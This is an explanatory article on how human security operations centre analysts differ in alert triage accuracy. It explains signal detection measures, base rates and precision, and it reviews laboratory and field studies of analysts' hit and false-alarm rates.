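# Individual differences among security analysts in alert triage and intrusion detection

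## What does an analyst decide about an alert, and how is accuracy scored?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's networks and computers for signs of attack. Some organisations staff their own SOC, and others pay an outside company. Software checks this activity first. An intrusion detection system compares network traffic with signatures, which are patterns that known attacks leave behind, and other tools look for suspicious behaviour on individual laptops and servers. When a tool finds either, it produces an alert. An analyst then decides whether the alert deserves further investigation, and this first decision is called alert triage.

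Two analysts can look at the same alert and decide differently. To find out how often this happens and which analyst is better, researchers need a way to score the decisions, but the obvious scores are poor.

### How an alert moves through a SOC

Most SOCs collect alerts in a security information and event management system (SIEM), which gathers logs from across the organisation and combines related alerts before analysts see them. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), an interview study with 21 practitioners from seven SOCs, reports that staff call the combined product an "alarm" and use "alert" for the output of a single tool. Here, "alert" covers both, because the analyst faces the same choice with either.

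Analysts work in tiers. According to *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), a survey of the field, tier-1 analysts are often junior and make the first assessment of an alert. They pass complex or severe cases to tier 2 for in-depth investigation and repair. Tier 3 handles major incidents and searches for attacks that no tool has flagged, and a tier-4 analyst manages the security operations centre. Responsibilities vary between organisations, but the tier-1 decision is almost always whether to escalate an alert or dismiss it.

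In *'Give Me Structure'*, Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) sort the information analysts use to make that decision into four groups. The analyst checks whether the alert is relevant (an attack on Linux software is usually no threat to a Windows machine), whether other alerts surround it, how the machine normally behaves, and whether there is evidence that an attack took place or succeeded. Much of the skill is tacit. Kersten and colleagues note that Tier-1 analysts usually receive training in internal procedures and systems, but little in how to weigh evidence. Different analysts therefore follow different strategies on the same alert.

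Wrongly dismissing an alert and wrongly escalating one have very different consequences. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, point out that a dismissed alert may get no further review. A wrong dismissal therefore lets an attack continue unseen, and the intruder can keep access, steal data or move on to other machines. *CORTEX* (2025) cites an IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. A wrong escalation does no direct damage, but it uses up the SOC's limited time. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, stress that needless escalations delay the investigation of serious ones.

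Alahmadi and colleagues recount that the American retailer Target installed a $1.6 million malware-detection tool months before its 2013 breach. The tool detected the attackers' malware, and the company's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alert to the SOC in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The attack succeeded even though Bangalore's decision to escalate was correct. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that scepticism towards the new tool may have played a part. If so, earlier false alarms contributed to the failure to act on a real one.

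### Why "false positive" is ambiguous

One lead analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". On further questioning, the interviewees distinguished false alarms, which have no security-related event behind them, from benign triggers. A benign trigger is an alert whose rule worked as its author intended, but on activity that the organisation considers legitimate.

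Outdated Java software is a typical benign trigger. A signature correctly identifies vulnerable versions, but many companies knowingly run them, so the SOC receives many accurate alerts that require no action. Other cases are less clear-cut. One signature looked for the words "drop table", which can appear in an attack on a database, and fired whenever one customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that benign triggers made up most of the 99%, and that the figure is therefore a poor measure of how well the tools work.

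Nothing in a benign trigger marks it as benign, so an analyst needs to know the network, and often the business, to recognise one. One interviewee's team investigated heavy outgoing traffic to another company before learning that their customer had just bought that company. Analysts who are new to an organisation can look poor at triage because they don't yet know facts like this.

Failed attacks also complicate scoring. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, a measurement study in a working SOC by Yang, Chen and colleagues, distinguishes attempts from true attacks. An attempt is hostile but may leave nothing to clean up, so whoever scores the analysts has to decide in advance whether escalating a failed break-in counts as correct.

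### The four outcomes

Once every alert has a label, "attack" or "harmless", each triage decision has one of four outcomes.

| | Analyst escalates | Analyst dismisses |
|---|---|---|
| Alert from a real attack | Hit | Miss |
| Harmless alert | False alarm | Correct rejection |

In this table, a false alarm is the analyst's error of judging a harmless alert to be a threat. The alert itself may have come from a tool error or a benign trigger.

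The hit rate, H, is the share of attack alerts that the analyst escalates (hits divided by hits plus misses). The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless alerts that the analyst escalates (false alarms divided by false alarms plus correct rejections). The miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F, so H and F are enough to calculate all four rates. Precision is the share of escalated alerts that are real attacks (hits divided by hits plus false alarms).

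A hit rate on its own means very little, because an analyst who escalates everything scores 100%. Axelsson (1999) observed a similar problem with automated detectors in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*: relaxing the definition of an intrusion raises a detector's hit rate and its false-alarm rate together. In Axelsson's example, someone who calls everything with a large red nose a clown will find all the clowns but will also mistake Rudolph the reindeer for one.

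### Evidence and threshold

Signal detection theory separates how well an analyst can tell attacks from harmless alerts from how readily the analyst escalates, both of which affect the hit rate. The psychologist John Wixted sets out the standard version in *Signal Detection Theory* (2026). Each alert gives the analyst some evidence that an attack is under way. This evidence is stronger on average for attacks, but its strength follows a bell curve for each type of alert, and the two curves overlap, so some harmless alerts look more suspicious than some attacks. The analyst sets a threshold, escalates alerts with evidence above it and dismisses the rest.

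Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the analyst separates attacks from harmless activity. It is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is negative for analysts who escalate readily and positive for those who are reluctant to escalate.

Both follow from H and F by a short calculation. Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve below which a share p of the curve lies, so that z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Place the harmless curve's centre at 0, the attack curve's centre at d′ and the threshold at t. The share of harmless alerts above the threshold is F, which gives t = −z(F). The share of attack alerts above it is H, which gives d′ − t = z(H). Adding the two equations yields

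d′ = z(H) − z(F).

The midpoint between the curves lies at d′/2, and subtracting it from t yields

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2.

The formulas can't be used when an analyst catches every attack or never raises a false alarm, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. The usual fix, which Wixted describes, is to replace a hit rate of 1 with 1 − 0.5/N, where N is the number of attack alerts the analyst saw. A false-alarm rate of 0 becomes 0.5/N, where N is the number of harmless alerts. For example, an analyst who catches 25 attacks out of 25 gets a hit rate of 0.98.

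This correction gives analysts who miss nothing a lower d′ when the test contains fewer attacks. Suppose two analysts each have a false-alarm rate of 0.10 and miss no attacks, but one saw 10 attacks and the other saw 100. Their corrected d′ values are 2.93 and 3.86, respectively.

Very low false-alarm rates also make it hard to explain a falling hit rate. In *Beyond detection rate*, a paper on people who watch for rare events over long periods, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain that a loss of sensitivity lowers the hit rate and raises the false-alarm rate, whereas growing caution lowers both. If a person starts with almost no false alarms, that rate has no room to fall, so an observer cannot tell growing caution from a loss of sensitivity.

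### Two analysts with the same sensitivity

Suppose analyst A escalates 90% of attacks and 30% of harmless alerts, while analyst B escalates 70% of attacks and 10% of harmless alerts. A's figures are plausible. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated incident investigation, estimates that tier-2 analysts catch roughly 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of harmless alerts.

For A, z(0.90) = 1.28 and z(0.30) = −0.52, so d′ = 1.81 and c = −0.38. For B, z(0.70) = 0.52 and z(0.10) = −1.28, so d′ is again 1.81 and c = +0.38. Both analysts distinguish attacks from harmless activity equally well. They differ only in where they set the threshold, with A well below the midpoint and B equally far above it. Here is how each handles 10,000 alerts when 1 in 100 is an attack.

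| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 90 | 70 |
| Misses | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms | 2,970 | 990 |
| Correct rejections | 6,930 | 8,910 |
| Precision | 2.9% | 6.6% |
| Percent correct | 70% | 90% |

Which analyst should a SOC prefer? A catches 20 more attacks at the price of 1,980 more needless escalations, or 99 for each extra attack. If a needless escalation costs a senior colleague ten minutes, that is 330 hours of work. The choice depends on what a miss costs, which neither d′ nor c can settle. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) states the general rule: the best threshold follows from the costs of the outcomes and from the base rate, the share of alerts that come from real attacks. If correct decisions cost nothing, the rule for the model above is

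best c = ln[(1 − p)K_F / (pK_M)] / d′,

where p is the base rate, K_F the cost of a false alarm and K_M the cost of a miss. At 1 attack in 100, A's threshold is ideal if a miss costs about 200 times as much as a false alarm, and B's is ideal if it costs about 50 times as much. (Whether people really move their thresholds when attacks become rarer is an empirical matter.)

Percent correct is misleading for this pair. In the table, B scores 90% and A scores 70% because nearly all the alerts are harmless and B dismisses more of them. An analyst who dismissed every alert unread would score 99%. In a test with equal numbers of attack and harmless alerts, A and B would both score 80%, which would hide the difference between them. Wixted gives a case in which even a balanced test misleads. One person gets 84% right and another 74%, yet both have a d′ of about 2, and the lower scorer merely says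 "yes" more freely.

Other single scores have the same weakness. *SIR-Bench* combines the hit rate with the rate of correct rejections, weighting hits much more heavily. Its formula gives analyst A 0.88 and analyst B 0.72, which reverses their ranking. Such a score is reasonable for a SOC where the relative harm of misses and false alarms matches the weights, but it cannot show whether two analysts differ in discernment or only in caution.

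The difference also matters for an AI intrusion trial, a test in which an AI system tries to break into or move through a network that people are defending. If the attack triggers a single alert, it gets past analyst A one time in ten and past analyst B three times in ten, so the same AI's measured success rate is three times as high against B as against A.

### When attacks are rare

Analysts who separate attacks from harmless activity fairly well can still have a precision of only 3% or 7%, because the base rate of attacks is low. Precision equals pH / [pH + (1 − p)F], where p is the base rate, H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. When p is tiny, false alarms far outnumber hits.

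Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the journal version of the 1999 paper, works through the consequences for automated detectors. Its example is a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so only 2 records in 100,000 relate to an attack. If a detector never misses and wrongly flags just 1 harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alerts are real. Cutting its hit rate to 70% lowers that share only to 58%, but raising its false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 lowers the share to about 2%, even with perfect detection. The false-alarm rate therefore limits the detector, and Axelsson expected operators to start ignoring alerts long before the share fell that low.

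Axelsson acknowledged that the inputs were assumptions and knew of no experiments on how many false alarms security staff would tolerate. But the argument depends only on attacks being rare, and later measurement supports this. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, report that only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks in the SOC that Yang and colleagues measured.

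Axelsson's calculation also applies to the analyst, whose input is the detector's output. The base rate for triage is therefore the share of real attacks among the detector's alerts, which varies widely. One practitioner whom Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed found 1 real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another found 50 in 200. Tsegai and colleagues built a test set of 1,247 alerts that included 225 attacks. In Ghifiardi and Rachman's set of 74,909 alerts from a production system, analysts had marked half as threats, a high share that Ghifiardi and Rachman attribute to the SIEM's filtering. With H and F unchanged, analysts A and B would have the following precision at four of these base rates.

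| Base rate | Source of the base rate | Precision of A | Precision of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Ndichu and colleagues | 0.03% | 0.07% |
| 1% | One practitioner in Alahmadi and colleagues | 2.9% | 6.6% |
| 18% | Tsegai and colleagues | 40% | 61% |
| 50% | Ghifiardi and Rachman | 75% | 87% |

Precision is almost useless for comparing analysts at two different SOCs unless the base rate of real attacks among alerts is the same at both. It is more informative within one SOC, where analysts draw on the same stream of alerts, but it still depends on both how well an analyst distinguishes real attacks from false alarms and how cautious they are about calling an alert real.

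The base rate also brings out a second ambiguity in "false positive". Writers use the phrase, or a "rate" based on it, for three different fractions. The lead analyst's 99% was the harmless share of the alerts that reached the SOC. Ndichu and colleagues define the false positive rate as the share of harmless alerts that an analyst marks as malicious, which is F. Ghifiardi and Rachman's "benign escalation fraction" is the share of escalated alerts that prove harmless, or 1 minus precision. For analyst A at a base rate of 1%, these fractions are 99%, 30% and 97%. Without a definition, a reader cannot tell whether "a false positive rate of 97%" describes a tool that produces mostly harmless alerts, an analyst who marks most harmless alerts as malicious, or an ordinary analyst working when few alerts are malicious.

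### What d′ and c take for granted

The formulas hold only if both curves have the same width. Attacks range from noisy scans to quiet theft of passwords, so they may well vary more than harmless activity, and then d′ changes with the threshold. Suppose the attack curve is 1.5 times as wide as the harmless one and their centres are two harmless standard deviations apart. An analyst with a false-alarm rate of 0.30 would catch 84% of attacks, giving a d′ of 1.51. With a false-alarm rate of 0.10, the same analyst would catch 68%, giving a d′ of 1.76, and would seem better at telling attacks from harmless activity only because of being more cautious. Wixted notes that real data often depart from equal widths and recommends measures that allow for this, such as the area under the curve that plots H against F as the threshold moves. To draw that curve, researchers need more than a yes or no for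 each alert, such as the analyst's confidence rating.

The model also puts all the evidence on a single scale. Real triage draws on the four groups of information that Kersten and colleagues list, and an analyst may read web traffic well but login records badly. A single d′ averages over these strengths and weaknesses, so it depends on which alerts are in the test. Analysts also choose how long to keep looking, which partly determines what evidence they have, so d′ reflects diligence and available time as well as skill at judging the evidence.

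Scoring accuracy requires a correct label for every alert. Tsegai and colleagues replayed the logs of a recorded attack and counted any alert that matched no recorded attack step as harmless. Kersten and colleagues used a tier-2 analyst's judgement as the correct label. Ghifiardi and Rachman used the verdicts of the SOC's own analysts, which is workable for testing software but circular for testing the analysts themselves. If a label is wrong, a correct decision counts as an error, and disputed labels can produce apparent differences between analysts.

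## How widely do people differ in laboratory triage tasks?

The most direct way to compare people is to give them the same alerts. In a laboratory, researchers choose the alerts, so they can decide in advance which ones count as attacks, and no participant already knows the network. Few researchers have tried this. Roden and Layman explain in *Cry Wolf* (2020) that security professionals are hard to recruit because their work is sensitive, and that training volunteers on real detection software is impractical. Most laboratory studies therefore rely on students, simplified tools or both.

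### Fifty alerts about impossible travel

For *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) recruited 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington in autumn 2019. Each volunteer played a junior analyst who had to escalate possible attacks to a senior colleague and dismiss everything else. All the alerts concerned "impossible travel", in which one user logs in from two cities in less time than it takes to travel between them. In one example, the logins came from Seattle and Moscow, 1.75 hours apart.

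Such an alert can be harmless, because a login can seem to come from the wrong city when the user is on a mobile phone, a cloud server or a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through a server elsewhere. Each alert therefore listed the cities, the successful and failed logins from each, the type of internet provider, the time between logins and the likelihood that the user had a VPN. Volunteers could also open a "Security Playbook" at any time to see how to weigh these facts, whether each city was a low, medium or high concern, and typical travel times.

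After five practice alerts with answers, the volunteers judged 50 alerts without feedback. They could choose "I don't know", but did so in only 0.9% of decisions. Two extra alerts included instructions on which answer to select, to check that the volunteers were paying attention. One person failed this check, which left 51 people to analyse.

One group of 25 people saw 25 attacks and 25 harmless alerts. The other group, of 26 people, saw 7 attacks and 43 harmless alerts. The harmless share was therefore 50% for one group and 86% for the other, but nobody told the volunteers this. (Layman and Roden call the harmless share the "false alarm rate", and their "sensitivity" is the hit rate, not d′.)

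| Measure | Group | Mean | Median | SD | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 50% harmless | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Hit rate | 86% harmless | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 50% harmless | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 86% harmless | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Share correct | 50% harmless | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
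| Share correct | 86% harmless | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.98 |

In both groups, at least one person caught every attack and at least one missed about 70% of them. The mean hit rates are lower than the medians because a minority did badly. This is clearest in the 86% group, where the median volunteer caught six attacks out of seven but the mean hit rate was 0.69. Some of the spread is luck, particularly in this group, where a single decision changes a person's hit rate by 14 percentage points.

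The least accurate person in the 50% group got half the alerts right, which is what tossing a coin would achieve on average. The shares correct were similar in the 86% group, but dismissing every alert unread would have scored 86% there. At least half the volunteers in that group scored lower than that because they were trying to catch attacks.

Precision varied most, from 0.09 to 1.00 in the 86% group. Random escalation would give a precision of about 0.14 in that group, so the person who scored 0.09 escalated a smaller share of the attacks than of the harmless alerts. In the 50% group, random escalation would give 0.50, and everyone scored higher.

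The difference in the base rate of attacks is enough to explain the gap in precision between the two groups. Layman and Roden suggest instead that people who saw more attacks became better at recognising what not to escalate. Their paper gives no false-alarm rates for the volunteers, but the averages imply them. In the 50% group, the share correct is the average of the hit rate H and 1 − F, where F is the false-alarm rate, so 0.75 = (0.78 + 1 − F)/2 and F is about 0.28. In the 86% group, 0.76 = 0.14 × 0.69 + 0.86 × (1 − F), so F is about 0.23. The 86% group therefore escalated a slightly smaller share of the harmless alerts. With the 50% group's hit and false-alarm rates, a person facing 7 attacks and 43 harmless alerts would have a precision of about 0.31, close to the 86% group's median of 0.33.

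*An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, Roden's (2019) master's thesis on the same experiment, reports that individual false-alarm rates had a standard deviation of 0.19 in the 50% group and 0.14 in the 86% group. The 50% group's mean in the thesis was 0.32, so a person one standard deviation below it would escalate 13% of harmless alerts and a person one standard deviation above it would escalate 51%. In a SOC, the second person would send senior staff almost four times as many needless escalations as the first.

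### How the answer key and the students affected the spread

The thesis used an earlier answer key, which counted 2 of the 86% group's 50 alerts as attacks. On that key, the group's mean hit rate was 0.98 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the 26 people missed one attack between them. The published paper counts 7 of the 50 as attacks, which lowered the mean hit rate to 0.69 and raised the standard deviation to 0.25, although the volunteers' decisions were the same.

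The two means imply that volunteers escalated about 57% of the alerts that changed from harmless to attack. These were evidently doubtful cases, and people disagreed about them. Almost everyone caught the two original attacks, one of which Roden had designed to be obvious, so those alerts showed almost no difference between people. The spread in hit rates therefore depends on the difficulty of the alerts as well as on the people. A test full of obvious attacks would make analysts look alike, even if they differed greatly on subtle ones.

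Roden also records a mistake in assigning people to groups. The published paper describes random assignment, but all 20 students from an information security course were in the 50% group. This weakens comparisons between the groups, because they differed in background as well as in the alerts they saw. The mistake matters less for differences among people in the same group.

Some of the worst scores may reflect low effort rather than inability. Of the 52 volunteers, 41 came from two university courses, and they received course credit or a raffle ticket however well they did. Roden saw several students rush. The quickest quarter of participants all came from those courses and had lower hit rates than everyone else. Excluding them raised the 50% group's mean hit rate by only 0.04 on the earlier key, but the group's remaining members had similar hit rates, apart from one outlier.

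The experiment provides little evidence about expertise. Roden classed 38 of the 52 people as novices, and only two had both a background in cyber security and a good score on a short networking quiz. Those two had a mean precision of 0.77, against 0.49 for the novices, which Roden takes as a sign that experience helps. But both were in the 50% group, where precision averaged 0.75 on the same answer key. Their hit rate was slightly higher than their group's, at 0.90 against 0.84, but two people are too few to establish an advantage.

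### What security knowledge adds

Ben-Asher and Gonzalez (2015), in *Effects of cyber security knowledge on attack detection*, compared people with and without security knowledge. They built a simplified intrusion detection system and showed participants five scenarios. According to Roden, each scenario consisted of 20 network events, with a new one appearing every ten seconds. One scenario contained no attack, and the other four each contained one: website defacement, a program that eavesdrops on traffic, a flood of requests that blocks a service, or theft of confidential data. Participants had to spot malicious events and decide whether the whole sequence amounted to an attack.

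People with more security knowledge detected more of the malicious events and wrongly flagged fewer of the harmless ones. If they had only been more willing to escalate, they would have flagged more harmless events too, so they must have been better at telling the two kinds of event apart. They could also distinguish between types of attack, whereas novices responded to all types in much the same way.

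Knowledge helped less when participants had to decide whether a sequence was an attack. Ben-Asher and Gonzalez conclude that accurate decisions also require "situated" knowledge, meaning facts about the particular network, such as those analysts need to recognise a benign trigger. An expert who is new to a network may therefore have only a modest advantage over a novice. However, the gap between the average expert and the average novice does not show how much experts differ from each other.

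People also differ in where they look. Layman, Diffo and Zazworka (2014), in *Human Factors in Webserver Log File Analysis*, asked 65 IT professionals and novices to investigate excerpts from six webserver logs, which record the requests a website receives. Participants who did well relied on different log fields from those who did badly. If the choice of fields caused the difference in performance, training could narrow it. But the choice may only be a result of skill, because someone who understands an attack already knows which fields to check.

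Sommestad and Hunstad (2013), in *Intrusion detection and the role of the system administrator*, tested whether a skilled system administrator improves on the output of an intrusion detection system. They had five computer networks attacked over four days and compared the system's raw output with that of an administrator who used it. The administrator significantly increased the share of alerts that corresponded to attacks, without significantly reducing the probability of detecting an attack.

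The raw output is equivalent to an analyst who escalates every alert, with a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 1. The administrator evidently lowered the false-alarm rate without missing many more attacks. Layman and Roden's volunteers also filtered out most harmless alerts, but they missed an average of 22% of the attacks in one group and 31% in the other. The administrator's better result may not be due to expertise, because the alerts were different and a real drop in detection may not reach statistical significance in a small experiment. Comparing the administrator with the raw output also measures what a person adds to a detector, rather than how much administrators differ from one another.

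### Tasks that demand constant attention

Some laboratory tasks test attention more than judgement, and people can differ very widely on them. In *A Comparative Study of the Influence of Level of Automation and Reliability*, Cooke (2019) gave 172 psychology students a mock intrusion detection system. Each student watched 542 log events, 153 of them attacks, scroll past at a rate of one every two to three seconds. The student had to click a button for a virus, a worm (a program that spreads itself between computers) or a brute-force password-guessing attempt.

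The students' d′ averaged 0.72 with a standard deviation of 1.13. A d′ of zero means a person cannot tell attacks from harmless events. If the scores followed a bell curve, about a quarter of the students would have been below zero. Luck can explain very little of this spread because each student saw so many events.

Poor judgement is not the most likely explanation either. Cooke gives hit and false-alarm rates only as averages for each experimental condition. In one condition the display named the type of attack, though not always correctly, and students still caught only 27% of attacks. Many had probably misunderstood the task or stopped paying attention. The scoring also penalised slow reactions. Cooke assigned every click to the newest event on the screen, so a student who recognised an attack but clicked too late got a miss, and usually a false alarm as well. Cooke suspects the task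 was too hard and that scores clustered near the bottom of the scale. This may be true of the averages, but it would not by itself produce such large differences between students.

Vigilance tasks test how well people notice occasional signals during long, monotonous work. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) found only three designed for cyber defence, all from the US Air Force. In the earliest, McIntire and colleagues asked 20 military and civilian defenders to watch for three suspicious network addresses they had memorised, while also watching a graph for traffic above a red line. Mancuso and colleagues had participants look for log entries that matched at least three of four details of a hacker's transmissions. Sawyer and colleagues modified this task so that participants looked for new entries that repeated an address and port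 number already on the screen.

The review reports averages for these tasks but not how much people varied. The averages show that task design strongly affects performance. By the end of Sawyer and colleagues' task, participants caught about 44% of the signals when events came quickly and signals were rare, but around 78% in each of the other three conditions. That gap of 34 percentage points is larger than the standard deviation between people in either of Layman and Roden's groups. A person with a 60% hit rate on one task may therefore be no worse than a person with an 80% hit rate on another.

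The Western Australian Cyber Defense Task is a more recent alternative, tested on people closer to the profession. Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023), in *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense*, gave it to 25 working or trainee analysts. The men averaged 6.4 years' experience in cyber security and the women 5.0. They monitored three screens for an hour at a time. One showed icons that flickered when an intruder touched a decoy file, another a queue of alerts to rate from memory, and the third charts of which addresses had triggered too many alerts. Each person did the task twice, once at a constant difficulty and once as it became harder.

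The paper shows the spread in people's scores only as error bars on its graphs. The score is also hard to interpret. It equals hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms, so a person who misses many signals can get the same score as one who raises many false alarms. Because the formula leaves out correct rejections, readers cannot calculate d′ from the score.

Guidetti and colleagues report high reliability for the task, 0.96 when the difficulty rose and 0.85 when it stayed constant. These figures don't show that the task ranks analysts consistently, because the researchers averaged everyone's scores in each minute and then correlated the odd-numbered minutes with the even-numbered ones. If the whole group gradually gets worse, neighbouring minutes will have similar averages, and the correlation will be high even if no analyst is consistently better than another. A test of individual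 differences would correlate each person's score in the odd minutes with their score in the even minutes.

### From volunteers to working analysts

The finding most likely to apply to professionals is that people given the same instructions still made different decisions. Layman and Roden's volunteers had the same playbook, and everyone in a group saw the same alerts, yet their hit rates differed by up to 70 percentage points. SOCs also use written procedures to make triage consistent, but these may leave more room for disagreement than managers expect.

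The size of the spread is much less likely to carry over to professionals. Layman and Roden defend their use of students by arguing that SOCs often give triage to novices. But employers select and train their analysts, and someone who misses 70% of attacks might lose the job if anyone notices. This would make professionals more alike than students. On the other hand, a SOC may employ both new graduates and people with decades of experience, and some may know its network much better than others. A study of students cannot show which effect is stronger.

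Using only one type of alert creates a similar problem. Someone who misunderstands what the playbook says about VPNs will repeat the mistake on every alert where a VPN matters, which exaggerates the differences between people. In a mixed queue, an analyst's strengths and weaknesses would partly cancel out. Layman, Diffo and Zazworka found that accuracy depended on the type of attack, so the best person on impossible travel may be mediocre on web attacks. But the playbook also gave every volunteer the local facts that Ben-Asher and Gonzalez consider essential. Real analysts have to learn these facts for themselves, and some will know far more than others.

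Attacks were also much more common in these experiments than in most SOCs. They made up 14% or 50% of the alerts in Layman and Roden's experiment, depending on the group, and 28% of the events in Cooke's. If only 1% of alerts were attacks, a person with the 50% group's average hit and false-alarm rates would have a precision of about 3% instead of 80%.

The hit rate may change too. Roden describes an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock (2018) in which 30 people each checked 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. People detected a smaller share of the attacks when attacks were rarer. Layman and Roden found no significant difference in hit rates between their two groups, and suggest the effect may appear only when attacks are very rare. If so, the same people would catch a smaller share of attacks in a SOC than they did in the experiment.

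Researchers have a practical reason to make attacks common, because a short test with a realistic base rate would contain too few attacks to measure anyone's hit rate. At a base rate of 1%, a test would need 2,500 alerts to include 25 attacks. At about 20 seconds per alert, roughly the pace of Layman and Roden's volunteers, the test would take each person about 14 hours.

Laboratory tasks also leave out most of the investigation. Layman and Roden's volunteers saw all the relevant facts on one page, whereas a working analyst can search other logs, check a machine's history or ask a customer what happened. In their review, Guidetti and colleagues similarly criticize McIntire and colleagues' task for leaving out eight of the eleven core skills that the US Department of Defense expects of network defenders. Analysts who apply written rules equally well may still differ in whether they think to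 look for the evidence they need to decide a case.

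## How widely do working analysts differ on real alerts?

Field experiments avoid some weaknesses of laboratory tasks because the participants triage alerts for a living, use familiar tools and can search the logs for more evidence. But researchers have to borrow staff from a working SOC, so they can test only a few people on a few attacks. Two such experiments, one in the Netherlands and one in German-speaking Europe, give results for each analyst.

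### Ten tier-1 analysts in Eindhoven

Kersten and colleagues tested ten tier-1 analysts at the Eindhoven Security Hub, a commercial SOC that monitors networks for small and medium-sized organisations. All ten were interns from a university security programme who had just joined the SOC. Each analyst judged 80 alerts in a near-identical copy of the SOC's working environment and marked each alert "interesting" (escalate) or "not interesting" (dismiss). At the planned ten minutes per alert, this came to more than 13 hours per person.

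The experiment used 200 alerts. Kersten and colleagues took 178 from a customer's network of more than 1,500 machines. The SOC collected data from this network only for technical tests, so the analysts had not already investigated the alerts. The other 22 came from recorded traffic of ten malware infections, which the researchers replayed through the SOC's sensors because real attacks are too rare to collect in a few weeks.

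A tier-2 analyst, working blind, labelled 50 of the 200 alerts, including all 22 from the replayed attacks. Labelling the rest would have taken the analyst away from normal duties for too long. Each tier-1 analyst's score is therefore based on only 20 alerts, 8 to 11 of which were attacks.

Five analysts followed a written procedure and five worked as they normally would. The procedure lists 13 checks in four stages. Each stage covers one of the groups of information described earlier, from the alert's relevance to evidence of an attack. The procedure sets no thresholds, so the analyst still makes the decision.

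Both groups worked through the same five sets of 80 alerts, so each analyst with the procedure had a counterpart without it who judged the same alerts. The table lists these pairs.

| Alert set | Analyst | Procedure | Attacks caught | Harmless alerts dismissed | Escalated, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Yes | 8 of 9 (89%) | 11 of 11 | 14 |
| A | 8 | No | 8 of 9 (89%) | 10 of 11 | 11 |
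| B | 2 | Yes | 7 of 8 (88%) | 11 of 12 | 10 |
| B | 10 | No | 3 of 8 (38%) | 11 of 12 | 12 |
| C | 3 | Yes | 7 of 8 (88%) | 11 of 12 | 14 |
| C | 7 | No | 4 of 8 (50%) | 11 of 12 | 8 |
| D | 4 | Yes | 8 of 8 (100%) | 11 of 12 | 15 |
| D | 9 | No | 5 of 8 (63%) | 12 of 12 | 7 |
| E | 5 | Yes | 9 of 11 (82%) | 9 of 9 | 14 |
| E | 6 | No | 9 of 11 (82%) | 9 of 9 | 9 |

Without the procedure, hit rates ran from 37.5% to 88.9%, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. With it, they ran from 81.8% to 100%, with a standard deviation of 7 points.

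Any two analysts in the same group had only 20 of their 80 alerts in common, so the gap between analyst 10 and analyst 8 could partly reflect harder attacks in set B. But analyst 2 caught seven of the eight attacks that analyst 10 faced, so set B can't have been very hard for someone following the procedure.

The analysts barely differed on the alerts labelled harmless, where nobody made more than one mistake. They appear to have differed more on the unlabelled alerts, which all came from the customer's ordinary traffic and so were probably harmless, although nobody checked. If they were harmless, only 3 of the 12 alerts that analyst 10 escalated were attacks, a precision of 25%, while all 9 that analyst 6 escalated were attacks.

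### What the procedure changed

Analysts who followed the procedure got 92% of the labelled alerts right, compared with 82% for the others. In Kersten and colleagues' statistical model, the odds of a correct decision were 167% higher with the procedure (p = 0.035). The improvement came entirely from catching more attacks. The procedure group caught 39 of 44, and the other group caught 29. Both groups correctly dismissed 53 of the 56 harmless alerts.

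The procedure may not account for all of the improvement. Kersten and colleagues recruited the analysts in two batches over six months. They gave the procedure to everyone in the first batch, to check that it worked before taking up more of the SOC's time. Any difference between the two batches would therefore look like an effect of the procedure. The first batch also received extra training from a tier-2 analyst and had to fill in a worksheet for every alert, which may have made them more careful.

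The improvement was also uneven. In sets A and E, the analyst without the procedure caught as many attacks as the one with it, so the whole difference of ten attacks came from the other three sets. Perhaps analysts 6 and 8 already worked thoroughly and had little to gain from a checklist. If so, a procedure would make analysts more alike mainly by helping the weaker ones.

The analysts' notes show the reasoning behind the weaker decisions. People without the procedure typically dismissed an alert because of a single fact. One analyst dismissed a real connection to an attacker's server because it contained only ten packets of data, believing that anything below 50 could be ignored. The SOC had no such rule for this type of alert. Kersten and colleagues later learned that staff considered the number relevant to password-guessing attacks, which were unrelated to this alert.

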